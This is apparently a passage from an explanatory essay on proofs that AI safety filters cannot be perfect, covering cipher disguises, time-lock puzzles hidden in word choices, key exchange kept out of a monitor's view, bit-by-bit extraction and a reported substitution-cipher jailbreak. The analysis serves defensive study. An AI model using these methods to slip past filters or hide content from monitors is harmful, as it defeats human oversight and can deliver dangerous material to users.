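In practice, step 2 is the weak point. To describe that swap, the user would already have to know the sentence "Knead the dough". Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and would use a general cipher instead. Such a cipher turns the recipe into gibberish, which a filter can block without understanding it, though this also harms legitimate users. Word substitution is more practical because a user who doesn't know a bread recipe can still guess that it will mention flour and an oven.

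Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves harmfully. This limits filters on requests as well as answers, since both can contain programs. But the theorem assumes texts of unlimited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a perfect filter always exists for answers up to a fixed length, because the forbidden answers form a finite list.

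This result is compatible with the proof about reversible transformations, which also covers answers of limited length, because the two define forbidden answers differently. Amer and colleagues use a fixed list, which either includes "Shape the brick" or doesn't, while Glukhov and colleagues' definition depends on what the reader can decode, which no list of answers can settle. The list would also be impossibly long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens.

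### A question locked in a puzzle

A perfect filter could exist and still take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters with limited computing time. Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts and depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

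where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and n is the product of two secret primes. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. Nobody knows a way to skip steps or share them among many computers. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, which is 7 × 11, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. The maker can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is also 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can find them from n in a reasonable time.

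An attacker can encrypt a question about bread, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the question, but a filter that runs for much less time can't.

The filter could still block anything that looks like a puzzle, so the attacker in the proof hides the puzzle in ordinary text. For example, a program could write harmless gardening questions, using random bits to choose between words such as "tomatoes" and "beans". The attacker replaces the random bits with the encrypted question and its puzzle, and the filter still receives only a gardening question. A specially built model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden question.

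Ball and colleagues prove that these prompts are computationally indistinguishable from the program's usual ones. This means that for every filter within the time limit,

|P(blocks a disguised prompt) − P(blocks an ordinary prompt)| ≤ δ

where δ is very small. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary gardening questions, it can block at most 1% + δ of the disguised ones. The two kinds of prompt aren't identical, and anyone with enough time could tell them apart.

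The 2025 paper also covers slower filters, as long as they run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Its two results for these filters require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the model and attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key that even the filter knows, and the proof assumes secure public-key encryption. Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions but haven't proved them.

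### A puzzle in the answer

Ball and colleagues allow a stronger filter for answers. It reads both the prompt and the answer, and it can run longer than the model as long as its running time is polynomial. They construct a model whose harmful answers contain hidden time-lock puzzles and are indistinguishable from harmless ones. The harm appears only when someone solves the puzzle.

Reading the prompt doesn't help the filter because the answer contains everything needed to solve the puzzle. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this theorem measures harm from the answer alone. It therefore doesn't cover a disguise that depends on the prompt, such as the brick recipe.

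In the proof, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the model's running time, so the puzzle would be useless to someone who needs the answer today. The conclusion of the 2026 paper describes a more practical limit, which is that an output filter fails if it has less computing power than the person or system using the answer. For example, if a filter has one second to check an answer and the user has a day to decode it, the user has 86,400 times as long.

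| Result | What the filter reads | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, reversible transformations | answer | any | none | the filter doesn't know which disguises the user can reverse |
| Ball and colleagues, time-lock puzzles in prompts | prompt | much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles | a model built to find and solve them |
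| Ball and colleagues, secret keys | prompt | any polynomial-time filter | one-way functions | the model and user share a secret |
| Ball and colleagues, public keys | prompt | any polynomial-time filter | public-key encryption | the model holds the matching private key |
| Ball and colleagues, time-lock puzzles in answers | prompt and answer | any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model | time-lock puzzles | harm that appears only when someone solves the puzzle |

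In theory, answers are harder to filter than requests. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about reversible transformations covers answers, and they have no equivalent for requests. When the model and the attacker don't cooperate, Ball and colleagues' result for prompts holds only if the filter is much faster than the model, while their result for answers doesn't need that condition. But they also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, as in a plain bread recipe, so their result for prompts matters most when the answer is disguised too.

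### From constructed models to real ones

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, including future ones. Marinov and Fitzgerald's *Lecture 18* (2026) describes it more narrowly, based on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem. The proof builds a malicious model around an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that an attacker can get past the filters on a model already in use.

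Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body filtering a model it can't inspect needs a method that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to make their argument. That is a good argument against relying on external filters for untrusted models. A developer guarding its own model has a different problem, because an ordinary model doesn't search gardening questions for hidden puzzles. The attacker would have to tell it to do so, and the filter could read that instruction.

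The model would also need to solve the puzzle correctly. If it got each squaring right 99.99% of the time, it would finish 10,000 squarings without an error only about 37% of the time. A code tool would make the arithmetic reliable, but the developer could monitor what the model runs.

Real attacks use much simpler disguises. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem used a substitution cipher to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. Quanta attributes their success to weak filters, while Ball and colleagues attribute it to the models' safety training. Either way, the attack didn't depend on unbreakable cryptography, and a filter that could decode the cipher might have stopped it.

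The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model can take t sequential steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. For a model that can take a trillion steps, the filter would have to be a million times faster if ε = 0.5, but only about 16 times faster if ε = 0.9.

Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading models. But size is a poor measure of the gap between filter and model, because a larger model does much of its extra work in parallel. Reasoning matters more, since a model that reasons for thousands of tokens takes far more steps in sequence than a filter that gives an immediate verdict. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) likewise contrasts a filter's quick decision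 with the model's long chains of reasoning. A filter that reasons before deciding, like the second stage of OpenAI's scan, narrows the gap.

A filter could also reword prompts instead of blocking them. Changing "tomatoes" to "beans" would damage a puzzle hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues use watermarks, hidden signals designed to survive editing, to prove a similar limit for filters that edit prompts. The proof covers only edits the watermark can survive, and no known watermark survives every edit. Heavy rewording may therefore work, although it could also remove details an honest user needs.

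### Refusing when unsure

Gluch's lecture also covers an earlier defence, which looks for two rules that both fit the training examples but disagree about a new input, and abstains if it finds them. A filter trained only on plain English might find one rule that treats a Caesar-cipher question as baking and another that doesn't, so it would abstain. A proof shows that the defence rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, but it assumes that the filter can represent the correct rule. That assumption fails if recognizing the harm takes more computation than the filter has. The disguised gardening questions would get through, because a fast filter would abstain on them no more often than on ordinary ones.

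There appears to be no published rebuttal of either group's proofs, but Amer and colleagues show that impossibility theorems of this kind set no minimum on a filter's average error. For any given pattern of use, a filter that allows only a finite list of approved answers can block every forbidden answer while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of the others, though someone still has to compile the list.

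Glukhov and colleagues propose a practical version, in which the system returns only answers that fit approved templates. A recipe in cipher would almost never fit one. But a user could still extract a recipe through just two permitted answers, by assigning 0 to one and 1 to the other and having the model send the text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 200-character recipe would take 1,600 separate conversations, and an input classifier could block the instructions in any of them.

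A low average error doesn't guarantee little harm, because attackers look for the errors. If attackers make a share α of all requests, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, then

expected loss per request ≥ α × σ × λ

however rarely the filter fails for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy specify the error rate it tolerates, the expected use and the kind of attacker.

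### Looking beyond the text

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about reversible transformations doesn't cover an exchange classifier, which reads the request along with the output, because the request may reveal which transformation to reverse. Their other objections, based on Rice's theorem and on requests split across conversations, still apply.

A filter that sees the whole exchange might not learn the key, either. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how two parties can agree on a secret key through messages that anyone can read, and Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a user and a model could do the same. The model would have to keep a secret number out of its visible text. Ball and colleagues' theorem about answers covers filters that read both sides of the exchange, so it applies to exchange classifiers too.

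An activation probe falls outside both groups' assumptions, because their filters have no access to the model's internal states. In Ball and colleagues' construction for prompts, the model recovers the hidden question before answering it. A probe could check for baking at that point without solving the puzzle itself. The 2026 paper concludes that safety needs at least as many resources as capability, but this goes further than its theorems, which cover only filters outside the model and not probes inside it that use little compute.

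A probe can be unreliable even if the theorems don't apply to it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) leave internal states out of their analysis in *Position* because they consider these states at best an indirect sign of what the text means, and one that attackers could manipulate.

The theorem about time-lock puzzles in prompts doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but attackers might still fool such a filter. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had one would use the untrusted model at all. That objection is weaker for a developer who trusts the model but not its users. A second copy of the model could judge each exchange, perhaps doubling the computation.

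Amer and colleagues identify one case in which a very simple safeguard is enough. If a developer can list the forbidden actions, observe every action a program takes and stop any of them in time, a monitor can enforce the ban perfectly. For example, if the baking model controls an oven, a switch that blocks the command to turn it on works whether the user asks in English, Zulu or cipher. The switch can't stop the model from giving the user a recipe to bake elsewhere, because the developer then needs to block the text itself.
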